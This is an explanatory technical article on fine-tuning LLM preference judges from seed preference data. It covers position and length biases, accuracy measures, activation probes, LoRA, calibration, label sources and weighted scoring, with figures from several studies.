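# Fine-tuning a dedicated LLM judge on seed preference data

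## What a preference judge does and why one is trained separately

A preference judge is a language model that reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. Developers of language models use these judges instead of human raters, who are slow and expensive, or older automatic scores, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text and fail when a question has many good answers. The easiest way to get a judge is to prompt an existing chat model. The alternative is to train a separate model on pairs of answers where the better one is already known.

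### One judging task and its parts

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 judges two answers to a math question. The question is how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. Answer A is a single sentence giving the correct count, 19. Answer B is a two-case solution that correctly reaches −15 < x < 5 but miscounts the integers from −14 to 4 as 20. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently, compare both answers with its own solution, disregard their order and length, and finish with the letter A, B, or C (for a tie). It copied out answer B's working, including the miscount, and chose B. When the researchers gave it the question alone, it answered 19.

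The *judge prompt* is the fixed instructions, with slots for the question and the answers. The *verdict* is GPT-4's final letter, and the *rationale* is the working it wrote before that letter. GPT-4 served here as a *general model*, an instruction-tuned language model (one trained to follow requests) that is prompted to judge but not trained for it. A *judge model* is a separate language model trained to compare or grade other models' answers. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write the task as a mapping (Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V) from a question and two responses to an optional rationale C and a verdict V.

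A *preference pair* consists of a question, two answers, and a label marking which answer is better. The *seed preference data* is the starting set of pairs used to train a judge model. A label can come from a person who read both answers, or from the way someone built the pair, as when one answer reaches the known solution to a maths problem and the other doesn't.

Unlike the label for the integers question, which is a fact, the label for a short story reflects somebody's taste, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) raises the question of whose taste a judge applies. A general model applies the preferences it picked up in earlier training. Seed data lets a developer replace those with the preferences of its own raters or customers. Raters also disagree with each other, so perfect agreement with their labels is not a sensible target. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, Zheng and colleagues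 found that two human experts who both picked a winner agreed 81% of the time.

A judge can choose between two answers directly (*pairwise* judging) or grade each one separately, say from 1 to 10, and prefer the one with the higher grade (*pointwise* judging). Pointwise judging scales better, since ranking 16 answers takes 16 grades, while comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. But it can miss small differences that show up side by side, and absolute grades tend to shift when the judge's underlying model changes.

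The two formats also fail in different ways. A pairwise judge can have a *position bias*, a tendency to choose an answer because of its position in the prompt. A pointwise judge grades each answer separately, so it can't have this bias, but it can give both answers the same grade. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of judge from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same preference pairs. On questions with checkable answers, swapping the order of the two answers changed the pairwise judges' verdicts in 29 to 37% of cases, depending on the training variant. The pointwise judge gave both answers the same grade in 9% of cases.

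### What the verdicts are for

The most familiar use of a preference judge is to compare systems. *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a judge to choose training settings for five open models. Human experts then compared the resulting models with versions trained under the standard settings. Over 170 instructions, the experts preferred the model trained with the judge's settings in 79.8 cases on average and the standard version in 25.2.

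Verdicts can also label training data. A developer samples two answers from a model, uses the judge's verdict as the label in place of a human annotator's, and trains the next model on the result. Verdicts can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model receives a score for each answer it produces and shifts toward the kind that scored well. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) computes these scores from comparisons among answers to the same query. Judging errors do more damage when verdicts are used as rewards than when they are used to rank systems. A judge that favors long answers will misplace a few systems in a ranking, but as a source of reward it will train a model to write long answers.

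Reinforcement learning had a source of rewards before judges wrote verdicts. A *scalar reward model* is a language model that outputs a single number r(Q, R) for a question and one answer. It learns from the same preference pairs, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between scores into a probability:

P(R₁ is better than R₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(Q, R₁) − r(Q, R₂)]))

Training raises this probability for whichever answer the label favours. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The probability takes little compute and cannot depend on the order of the answers. But the model does no reasoning before it scores, so a person has no rationale to inspect and a hard pair gets no more computation than an easy one. Whitehouse and colleagues add that the scores are often poorly calibrated and generalize badly to new kinds of prompt. A judge that writes its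 verdict can reason through the problem first, although GPT-4's copied miscount shows that this reasoning may not help.

An intermediate kind of judge has spread in 2026. JEV, a commercial service, takes written instructions and named options as a prompted judge does, but returns only a probability for each option. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with sixteen other judges. JEV came within three points of GPT-6 where the verdict could be read directly from the text, but fell further behind in maths, code and logic, where the judge has to work it out.

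### Two ways to count a right verdict

Because of position bias, a careful evaluator shows a judge each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose the judge sees 100 pairs this way. It is right in both orders on 62 pairs, in only one order on 20, and in neither on 18.

*Average accuracy* is the share of correct verdicts averaged over the two orders, which is (2 × 62 + 20) / 200, or 72%. *Position-consistent accuracy*, sometimes called consistent or stable accuracy, is the share of pairs that the judge gets right in both orders, which is 62%. The gap between the two is always half the share of pairs on which the order decided the outcome. Here that is half of 20%, or 10 percentage points.

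Random guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% but a position-consistent accuracy of only 25%, because the judge must be right in both orders. A score of 40% is therefore below chance on the first measure and well above it on the second. Position-consistent accuracy also can't be calculated from average accuracy alone. A judge with an average accuracy of 72% could have a position-consistent accuracy anywhere from 44%, if it never gets a pair wrong in both orders, to 72%, if the order never affects its choice.

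| Judge | Average accuracy | Position-consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 72% | 62% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first answer | 50% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general model | 54.4% | 30.2% |
| J1-Llama-70B, judge model | 72.6% | 61.2% |

The last two rows show results from Whitehouse and colleagues on pairs with checkable answers. The 8-billion-parameter general model scores just above random guessing. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a real judge that behaves almost like the one that always picks the first answer. It chose the first response in more than 99% of judgments on swapped pairs. Its position-consistent accuracy must be below 2%, because choosing the same answer in both orders requires picking the second position once.

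Testing in only one order is worse than using either measure. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark of difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, the same Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.4% with the answers in one order and 42.3% in the other. Its position-consistent accuracy was 32.3%. Consistency alone is not enough either, since the judge in the worked example gives the same verdict in both orders on 80 pairs but is wrong on 18 of them.

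### From prompted GPT-4 to trained judges

The use of LLMs as judges first became common through prompting. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons where neither side called a tie, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. The first fine-tuned open judges appeared the same year. Wang and colleagues trained Meta's LaMA by *supervised fine-tuning* (further training in which a model learns to reproduce given target outputs) on 300,000 examples labelled by GPT-3.5. They had first discarded judgments that changed when the answers swapped places. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) used judgments from GPT-4 instead. Judges that trained on their own output followed in 2024, including the Self-Taught Evaluators, which learned from rationales they had generated. Judges trained by reinforcement learning followed in 2025.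 The J1 judges of Whitehouse and colleagues wrote a rationale and a verdict, and received a reward when the verdict matched the label. Training on 22,000 synthetic pairs in this way raised Llama-3.3-70B's position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 60.0%.

### Why train one now

In 2024, the reason to train a separate judge was accuracy. GPT-4o with a widely used judge prompt scored 56.57% in the original *JudgeBench* tests, not far above guessing. That reason no longer holds against the best general models. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) reports average JudgeBench accuracy of 94.7% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93.1% for GPT-5.6, both with extended reasoning. Cheaper judges do much worse. GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 84.4%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 70.1%, and Qwen3.5-4B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 65.6%.

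The case for training a separate judge therefore now rests more on cost. Li and colleagues paid about $12 per 1,000 judgments, or $12,000 per million, for GPT-6 at low reasoning effort, and that expense recurs with every new version of the model under test and every new batch of data. Letting a small open model reason avoids the fee but is slow. Subramanian raised Qwen3.5-4B to 84.0% this way, with a median time of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop GPU.

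A developer who trains a small judge hopes to pay for accuracy once, during training, instead of with every judgment. For the related task of sorting documents, *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter open judge on an operator's own traffic raised its accuracy from 80.6% to 91.1%. Claude Opus 5 scored 92.3% but cost roughly 280 times as much per task. The fine-tuning result comes from a single training run, and preferences may well be harder to learn than document categories.

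Two of the reasons Wang and colleagues gave in 2023 for training a separate judge have held up better than the accuracy argument. The first is that using an outside provider means sending it your data. The second is that the provider can change its model without saying how, after which new verdicts are no longer comparable with old ones, whereas a judge on your own machines stays the same.

A trained judge is not necessarily better than a general model. *SLMJury* (2026) found that Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter open model with no training for judging, matched the reference labels 89.55% of the time across eight benchmarks. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight specialised judges with four general models and found no consistent advantage for the specialists. On JudgeBench, the best general model scored 67.1% and the best of the eight specialists scored 65.8%; both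 have 70 billion parameters. Their own 14-billion-parameter judge reached 74.5%, so training can help. But their main comparison leaves out the untrained model they started from, which makes it hard to tell how much of that score came from training.

### The work in order

The developer first tests the general model on labelled pairs, presenting each pair in both orders, because the model may already be good enough. If it isn't, the developer collects seed pairs, puts each one in the prompt the judge will be given in use, and trains the model on them. Some developers repeat the cycle, using the newly trained judge to produce examples for the next round. Finally, the developer tests the judge on a *held-out set*, which consists of labelled pairs not used in training.

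Zheng and colleagues did most of this on a small scale in 2023. They first tested Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, on pairs of deliberately similar answers. With the default judge prompt, it gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped only 15% of the time, and 22.5% of its outputs did not follow the required format. They then trained it on 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Each training example put the question and answers into the default judge prompt and used the vote (A, B or tie) as the label. They did one round of training, with three passes over the data. Consistency rose to 65%, and the format errors disappeared because they had also changed the task to a choice among three labels, which left no free text to parse. On a test set of 3,000 votes, excluding ties, the trained judge agreed with the human voter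 85.5% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4.

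## Measuring how badly the general model judges, and finding out why

Published benchmark scores are a weak guide to how well a model will judge somebody's own pairs, because the same judge can do well on one kind of pair and fall below chance on another. The remedy also depends on why the judge fails, since a model that can't do the maths needs different help from one that scores answers higher for having bullet points. The first step is therefore to test the model on a small set of pairs from the real task.

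### Taking the measurement

The developer collects a few hundred real questions from the task, each with a pair of answers from the models the judge will compare. People who know what a good answer looks like mark the better one in each pair. It helps if two of them label some of the same pairs, because their rate of agreement shows how much of the judge's apparent error is ordinary disagreement between raters.

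Measuring a judge's accuracy takes at least about a few hundred preference pairs. If a judge is right on 70% of pairs, the sampling error is roughly 9 points either way with 100 pairs and 4.5 points with 400. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested nine ways of prompting and combining judges on 400 MT-Bench pairs and could reliably detect only differences of about 4 to 5 points.

The general model then judges every pair in both orders, using the prompt the developer plans to use later. The developer records the average accuracy, the position-consistent accuracy and the share of replies from which a script can't read a verdict. Unreadable replies need a separate column because counting them as wrong would make a formatting problem look like bad judgment, and dropping them would hide the problem. The developer also needs to set a rule for ties in advance. *JudgeBench* counts a pair as correct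 if the judge gives the right answer in one order and a tie in the other, and as wrong if it gives two ties or two contradictory verdicts.

Someone then has to read the errors, which is easiest after sorting them by whether the verdict changed when the answers swapped places. In the earlier example of 100 pairs, the judge's verdict changed on 20 and was wrong in both orders on 18. The 20 changed verdicts suggest position bias or close calls, but the 18 consistent errors need a different explanation.

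### What the errors look like

A judge has position bias if its verdicts follow the slot an answer is in. Suppose swapping the order of the answers changes its verdict on 60 pairs. If it picks whichever answer comes first both times on 50 of them, it leans toward the first slot. If the changes split evenly between the slots, it has no lean, and the order is only tipping close decisions. A judge with little lean can still contradict itself often. Soumik gave five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, pairs of identical answers, and none favoured one slot over the other by more than 4 percentage points. But when Soumik ran Claude Sonnet 4 in both orders on MT-Bench and recorded each contradiction as a tie, 32.8% of the final verdicts were ties. A more demanding prompt cut this to 12.5%.

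Swapping the order of the answers does not remove a judge's preference for length or polish. To detect this preference, the developer counts how often the wrongly chosen answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one, and compares that with how often the better answer has the same trait. LLMBar, a benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023), tests for it. Of its 419 pairs, 319 are adversarial, meaning that the worse answer departs from the instruction but often has attractive surface qualities. A judge that does well on the 100 natural pairs and badly on the adversarial ones is probably grading presentation.

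Formatting seems to sway the judges more than length does. Soumik showed them the same content as plain prose and as markdown (text with headings, bullets and bold type). On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The effect of length varied by judge. Llama-3.3-70B strongly preferred answers padded with extra elaboration, GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version.

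The judge's size also matters. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, studied fifteen judges and found a strong preference for elaborate answers in cheap judges, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and none in frontier ones. GPT-4o-mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time but marked down obvious filler, so the preference wasn't simply for length.

Xu and colleagues also show why nobody can diagnose this preference from verdicts alone. Suppose each answer *i* has a quality θᵢ and a marker xᵢ that is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The judge picks the first-shown answer *a* over *b* with probability

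P(a beats b) = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, c is the judge's taste for elaboration and κ is its lean toward the first slot. Now add some amount δ to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtract δ from c. Every probability stays exactly the same. A biased judge of plain but excellent answers therefore produces the same verdicts as a fair judge of elaborate ones that really are better, and collecting more verdicts doesn't help. Only κ escapes, because the developer can swap the order and leave the answers alone. Separating the rest takes some trusted labels or pairs that present the same content in two styles, which is a good reason to pay for labels before trying to correct anything.

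Some errors occur because the judge can't answer the question, however the responses are presented. *JudgeBench* is based on the idea that a model that can't reliably produce a correct answer will also struggle to recognise one. It sampled several GPT-4o answers to each of a set of hard questions, kept the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Because both answers came from the same model, their style gave little indication of which was right. This produced 350 pairs, 154 of them on general knowledge.

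Developers can run the same check on their own pairs by asking the model each question without showing it either answer. If it fails on the same questions it misjudges, it lacks the ability to answer them. If it succeeds, as GPT-4 did with the integers question, the answers in the judge prompt are misleading it. Another check is to add the correct answer to the judge prompt. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, on a task where the judge reads a long piece of reasoning and decides whether its final answer is correct. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 78.8% for Qwen3-32B with its reasoning mode off, and from 59.8% to 89.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so most of the errors had come from not knowing the correct answer.

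A judge can also assess the qualities of both answers correctly and still disagree with the label because it weights those qualities differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) collected overall verdicts from 21 judges on 50,013 pairs, and separately asked which answer had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, specificity and correctness. Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the quality comparisons (excluding two judges with severe position bias). On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, though all 19 rated plan B more specific. Agreement on whether the final answer was correct was only 66.0%, so different weighting explains disagreements about taste better than disagreements about fact.

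A rationale that describes both answers accurately but picks the one the raters rejected suggests that the model and the raters have different criteria. No general model can avoid this mismatch on every dataset, because preferences differ between datasets. Cao and colleagues found that wordier answers tended to win in one preference dataset and lose in another.

Formatting failures are the easiest to spot and can affect nearly every reply. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) report that their parser could extract a verdict from only 0.3% of replies by the open model Mistral-Small-24B. But the model was right 70.0% of the time when they compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible verdicts instead of parsing its text.

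Anyone using a judge in several languages should also break its errors down by language. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on professionally translated exam questions and found them least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. When the question and only one of the two answers were in English, most judges favoured the English answer. This may be partly because models favour text they can easily predict, but a measure of predictability explained only some of the effect.

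### Whether the right verdict is already inside the model

When a judge picks the worse answer, the model may lack the information needed to choose correctly, or it may have that information but not use it in its verdict. To try to tell which, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran 50 open judges, without changing them, on pairs of answers with human labels. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to predict from the judges' *activations* which answer the human label favours. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model passes on as the model computes its reply.

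The probe has two versions. The smaller one takes a single reading from each layer, roughly the verdict the model would give if it stopped there, and learns how much weight to put on each reading. For a 40-layer judge, that means 41 learned numbers, including a constant. The larger version uses a 48-number summary of the activations themselves.

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the judges' verdicts matched the human label 45.6% of the time on average, and 72% of the judges scored below chance. These verdicts come from *order-averaging*, which means adding up a judge's probabilities for each answer over both orders and picking the answer with the higher total. This gives one verdict per pair, while average accuracy scores two. The smaller probe reached 75.8% on the same pairs and the larger one 84.6%.

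The probe may have just learned to pick the shorter answer, a rule that alone scores 79.9% on these pairs. To check, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed whatever nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, could explain, then retrained the probe. The larger version still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control trained on shuffled labels. On a subset balanced for length, the probe scored 68.4% and the order-averaged verdict scored 48.2%.

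The 68.6% is the more informative figure, since the 84.6% partly reflects a quirk of the benchmark that the probe picked up. Even so, the probe was trained on labelled examples from LLMBar and the judges were not. It also transferred poorly, losing 29 points when moved from LLMBar to RewardBench 2, another preference benchmark. Mukherjee and Sitaram caution that the result doesn't show that a judge uses this information when it decides.

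They also edited activations while 41 of the judges were running. Switching off the few components most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for components chosen at random. Removing the activation pattern that tracks answer length eliminated the length bias but did not change agreement with human labels.

### A test that needs only the lengths

Reading activations takes some effort, so Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for a way to predict when it would be worthwhile. They train a classifier on the labelled pairs using only the lengths of the answers, and take its accuracy on held-out pairs as the score. A score near 50% means length doesn't help predict the label. When the score is high, length alone predicts most labels, and a judge with a different length preference can be badly wrong.

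| Benchmark | Length-only classifier | Verdict, one order | Verdict, order-averaged | Smaller probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
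| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% |

The figures are averages over the 50 judges. Across the eight benchmarks, the probe tended to gain more over the one-order verdict when the length-only score was higher (rank correlation 0.90). Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest reading activations when the length-only score is above about 75%.

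That threshold calls for some caution because it comes from eight benchmarks, and the easy RewardBench pairs meet it even though the probe beats plain order-averaging there by only 5 points. The results at the low end of the table are more persuasive. The probe did slightly worse than order-averaging on JudgeBench and on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It also had no advantage on two sets of human scores for answers in Indian languages, where the judge graded one answer at a time and so had no second answer whose length or position could mislead it. The JudgeBench result would be expected if the judges couldn't solve the problems, since there would then be no correct judgment to recover.

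### Whether fine-tuning is the right repair

Fine-tuning can make a judge less accurate. In the same paper, Mukherjee and Sitaram fine-tuned all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B on 3,349 human labels, and its accuracy on 590 other pairs fell from 70.0% to 65.9%. The smaller probe, trained on the same labels without changing the model's weights, reached 75.3%.

The loss came mostly from pairs about safety, where accuracy dropped from 71.6% to 56.9%. Without those pairs, fine-tuning improved accuracy slightly, from 69.0% to 71.5%, though the probe reached 78.1%. Training mainly taught the model the output format, raising the share of readable replies from 0.3% to 100%.

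This result is limited to one model and one training run with the software's default settings. Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't search for better settings. They say a tuned run might avoid the drop, and they don't claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning in general.

Their other comparison, which used 256 labels, four judges and three benchmarks, had the opposite result. Here they fine-tuned the judges with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 72.4% with LoRA and to 63.4% with the probe. On safety pairs, where full fine-tuning had done damage, LoRA raised accuracy from 66.7% to 75.3%, while the probe lowered it to 59.2%. So training a judge on preferences does not always cause the damage seen in the first experiment.

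Most of LoRA's gain came from adversarial LLMBar, where accuracy doubled from 43.7% to 88.1%. Those pairs have a simple pattern, and 256 examples are plenty to learn it. On JudgeBench, LoRA and the probe both ended at 53.7%, a point below the judges' starting accuracy. A few hundred labels didn't help judges that couldn't solve the problems. Whitehouse and colleagues did raise JudgeBench scores with reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs, a much larger undertaking.

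Small training sets helped less on a broader mix of preferences. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned four open judges with LoRA, using 256 labels from each of 17 data sources. Two judges' scores barely changed, one gained 1.9 points and Llama-4-Scout lost 2.1. With the full training set of about 37,500 pairs, the gains were 9.2, 6.8, 4.9 and 1.6 points.

They compared this with a method they call *reweighting*, which leaves the judge unchanged. It asks the judge about each of the 87 qualities separately, then fits one weight per quality so that the weighted total predicts the labels. With 256 labels per source, reweighting beat LoRA on all four judges, by 1.7 to 4.1 points. With the full set of labels, LoRA did better on three of the four. The drawback of reweighting is that asking about all 87 qualities in both orders takes 174 calls per pair, which defeats the purpose for anyone who wanted a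 cheap judge. A version with six qualities needs 12 calls.

Together, these experiments suggest that a few hundred labels can correct a simple, consistent fault, such as preferring longer answers. Teaching a judge someone's whole set of priorities takes thousands of pairs or more.

### Cheaper repairs to try first

The developer already has a labelled set and a list of causes, so trying a fix takes an afternoon. The developer should keep some of the pairs out of these trials, because the best of ten prompts tested on the same 300 pairs will look better than it is.

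It makes sense to try a clearer prompt first. In Soumik's tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with humans from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on 200 LLMBar pairs. It barely changed GPT-4o's agreement on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench figures count ties as a third label, so they are lower than figures that leave ties out. Giving the judge a list of criteria to score was less dependable. It never added more than about 2 points on MT-Bench, and it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's agreement from 66.5% to 58.5% on LLMBar.

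Criteria help when the model would otherwise have to guess what the raters wanted. Chen and colleagues found that adding them raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on one set of long research reports from 47.3% to 71.0%. On literature surveys ranked by content, the same change lowered its accuracy from 32.9% to 20.3%. There seems to be no way to know in advance whether criteria will help, but testing each prompt on the labelled pairs takes little effort.

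Warning the judge about its biases also helps a little. Mukherjee and Sitaram told six judges to ignore length and position, and average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 61.7%. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts reached only 58.1%. This makes sense, since a consistent bias will affect all five verdicts.

Running both orders takes one extra call. Averaging the two orders beat using a single order on seven of the eight benchmarks in the table above, and the average gain across all eight was about 5 points. The exception was adversarial LLMBar, where position bias had been partly masking a worse length bias.

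The method of combining the two verdicts affects accuracy. Soumik called a tie whenever they disagreed, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on LLMBar from 73.4% to 62.3%. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so each of those ties was an error. Averaging the probabilities still produces a winner when the verdicts disagree. If a model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the tie rule suits data in which real ties are common.

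Switching to a stronger model is the obvious fix for a judge that can't answer the questions, but a poor one for a difference in criteria. Subramanian reports that frontier models score above 90% on JudgeBench, which tests the first problem. In the tests of Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was much better than Qwen3-32B (with reasoning off) at checking final answers, 70.9% to 49.7%, but much worse at matching experts' rankings of survey content, 32.9% to 61.8%. With no criteria or reference answers in the prompt, Qwen3-32B, the older and smaller model, had the higher average across all their tasks.

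The last repair adjusts the judge's output and leaves everything else alone. It suits judges that give grades, since these often use the scale differently from people. In *Dirichlet calibration*, the developer takes the judge's probabilities q for the possible grades and replaces them with

softmax(W ln q + b)

where softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities, and W and b are a small matrix and vector fitted to human grades. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, tested how many labels this takes. They measured the gap between the judge's predicted grades and those of individual raters, with lower scores being better. On FLASK, a set of graded answers to instructions, 100 labelled items brought the error down from 0.960 to 0.557. LoRA fine-tuning on the same 100 items reached 0.575, and it needed further labels to decide when to stop training. On all three datasets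 they tried, calibration with 100 labels came within 0.011 of its score with the full training data. With 1,000 labels, on the one dataset where they tested that many, LoRA was clearly ahead, at 0.451 to 0.491.

These scores measure how well the judge reproduces the spread of human grades, not how well it picks the better of two answers. Some of the improvement can come from learning how generous the raters are. In one dataset, about 85% of the human grades for factual consistency were 5 out of 5, and a calibrator can learn that without getting better at telling summaries apart.

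Calibration can do even less for a pairwise judge. A calibrator uses only the judge's probabilities, not the answers themselves, so in practice it moves the cutoff at which a probability counts as a vote for A. That can cancel a bias toward one position, but order-averaging already does this. It can't correct a confident wrong verdict without also overturning right verdicts that were just as confident. Calibration is still useful if the developer wants to know when to send a pair to a person.

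Lyu and colleagues' method adjusts the activations of a single layer. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, it matched human grades better than calibration did but slightly less well than LoRA.

### When training is worth its cost

Training makes sense when the best repaired prompt still falls short on the labelled pairs, or works well enough only with a model too expensive for the job. The remaining errors must also be ones that labels can correct, such as differences in criteria, surface preferences or formatting failures, though cheaper fixes often work for the last two. The case for training is strongest when the judge applies a fixed criterion repeatedly, a task where some trained judges with only 8 billion parameters have beaten frontier models. If the errors come from questions the model can't answer, a reference answer in the prompt or a stronger model should come first.

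The method to try depends on how many labels are available. With around 100, calibration is the realistic option for a judge that gives grades. With a few hundred, and a length-only score above 75%, a probe or a short LoRA run is a reasonable experiment, provided the developer checks each type of pair separately. An overall average would have made the safety loss in Mukherjee and Sitaram's full fine-tune harder to see. A developer who wants the judge to learn a broad set of priorities should plan on thousands of pairs.

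The choice then depends on how many pairs need judging. If 3,000 labels cost $2 each and training costs $500, the trained judge costs $6,500 up front. At the $12 per 1,000 judgments that Li and colleagues paid for GPT-6, judging a pair in both orders costs 2.4 cents. If the trained judge is accurate enough and costs almost nothing to run, it becomes cheaper than the stronger model after about 270,000 pairs.

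## Getting seed pairs whose better answer is known

Labels account for $6,000 of the $6,500 in that example, so their source largely determines the cost of a trained judge, and it also determines what the judge learns. If the people who voted on the pairs skimmed both answers, the judge will learn the preferences of people who skim.

### Five sources of labels

| Source | Cost | Noise | Typical fault |
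|---|---|---|---|
| People rate answers for the project | High | Low with trained raters, high without | Habits of the particular raters |
| Votes from a public chatbot site | Almost nothing | High | Voters reward length, tone and formatting |
| Questions with checkable answers | Low | Very low | Few everyday questions have one right answer |
| Verdicts of a teacher model | Low | Depends on the teacher | The judge inherits the teacher's biases |
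| One answer made worse on purpose | Low | Low if someone checks the result | The way of making it worse leaves clues |

Careful human labelling is a large operation. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair on a six-step scale, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and justify the choice in a sentence or two. The raters could search the web but not consult a language model. Raters of science answers needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. More than 6,400 people took part and produced 40,476 pairs.

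Even so, the labels differ by vendor. One company's raters mostly called an answer "better", while a second company's raters, who handled the non-English pairs, tended to rate the two answers as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suspect the difference comes from either the vendors' training or easier questions.

Public votes cost almost nothing to collect because users cast them while doing something else, but for the same reason they can be careless. *compar:IA* (2026), about a chatbot comparison site run by the French government, warns that some users may not read both answers, that others may judge by length, tone or formatting, and that a faster reply may seem better. Such judgments could be dangerous in medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with lower scores on the safety-critical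 parts of a rubric. But in the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, length, sentiment and politeness each did little to distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones.

If a question has a known solution, the developer can pair a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, as *JudgeBench* did, without using a rater. The label is rarely wrong, although an answer can reach the right number through bad reasoning. These pairs teach a judge to recognise correct answers, which is little help if the judge will mostly compare customer-service replies.

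A teacher model can label any pair, but its errors go into the labels. GPT-4, the teacher for several early datasets, favoured its own responses and scored only 86.0% on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer. Today's frontier models are more accurate, but a judge trained on their labels still learns their preferences, and the provider's terms may restrict commercial use of the labels.

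### ALMA and its 4,000 human grades

Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) showed in *ALMA* that a small set of human grades can be effective. They generated two responses to each of 2,000 prompts with Llama models and asked people to grade every response from 0 to 10. Each grade had a written definition, from "unusable" through "average" to "outstanding". They used eleven grades because they found that a scale of 1 to 5 gave too many answers the same grade.

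They then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, which had no instruction training, on the 4,000 graded responses to make a pointwise judge. The same kind of data can train a pairwise judge, but a prompt gives a preference pair only if its two responses have different grades, so 2,000 prompts give at most 2,000 pairs.

Whole-number grades often tie. But before the model writes a grade, it assigns a probability p(k) to each possible grade k. Yasunaga and colleagues used these probabilities to compute an average:

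score = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 10 × p(10)

Suppose the judge gives answer A a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of a 10, and gives answer B a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of an 8. Both would receive a written grade of 9. Their weighted scores are 9.3 and 8.7, so A wins.

On RewardBench, the base model scored 49.2% with three examples in the prompt and no training. Fine-tuning on the human grades raised this to 66.9%, and weighted scoring raised it to 84.6%. The 17-point gain that Yasunaga and colleagues credit to weighted scoring is about as large as the gain from fine-tuning on the labels. It required no additional labels, because weighted scoring only changes how the judge's output is read.

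Later work suggests that most of the weighted score's benefit comes from breaking ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the weighted score with the most likely grade, giving half credit for a tie. The weighted score raised accuracy on RewardBench from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. With the most likely grade, the Llama judge tied on 35% of the pairs, and the weighted score picked the better answer in 69% of those.

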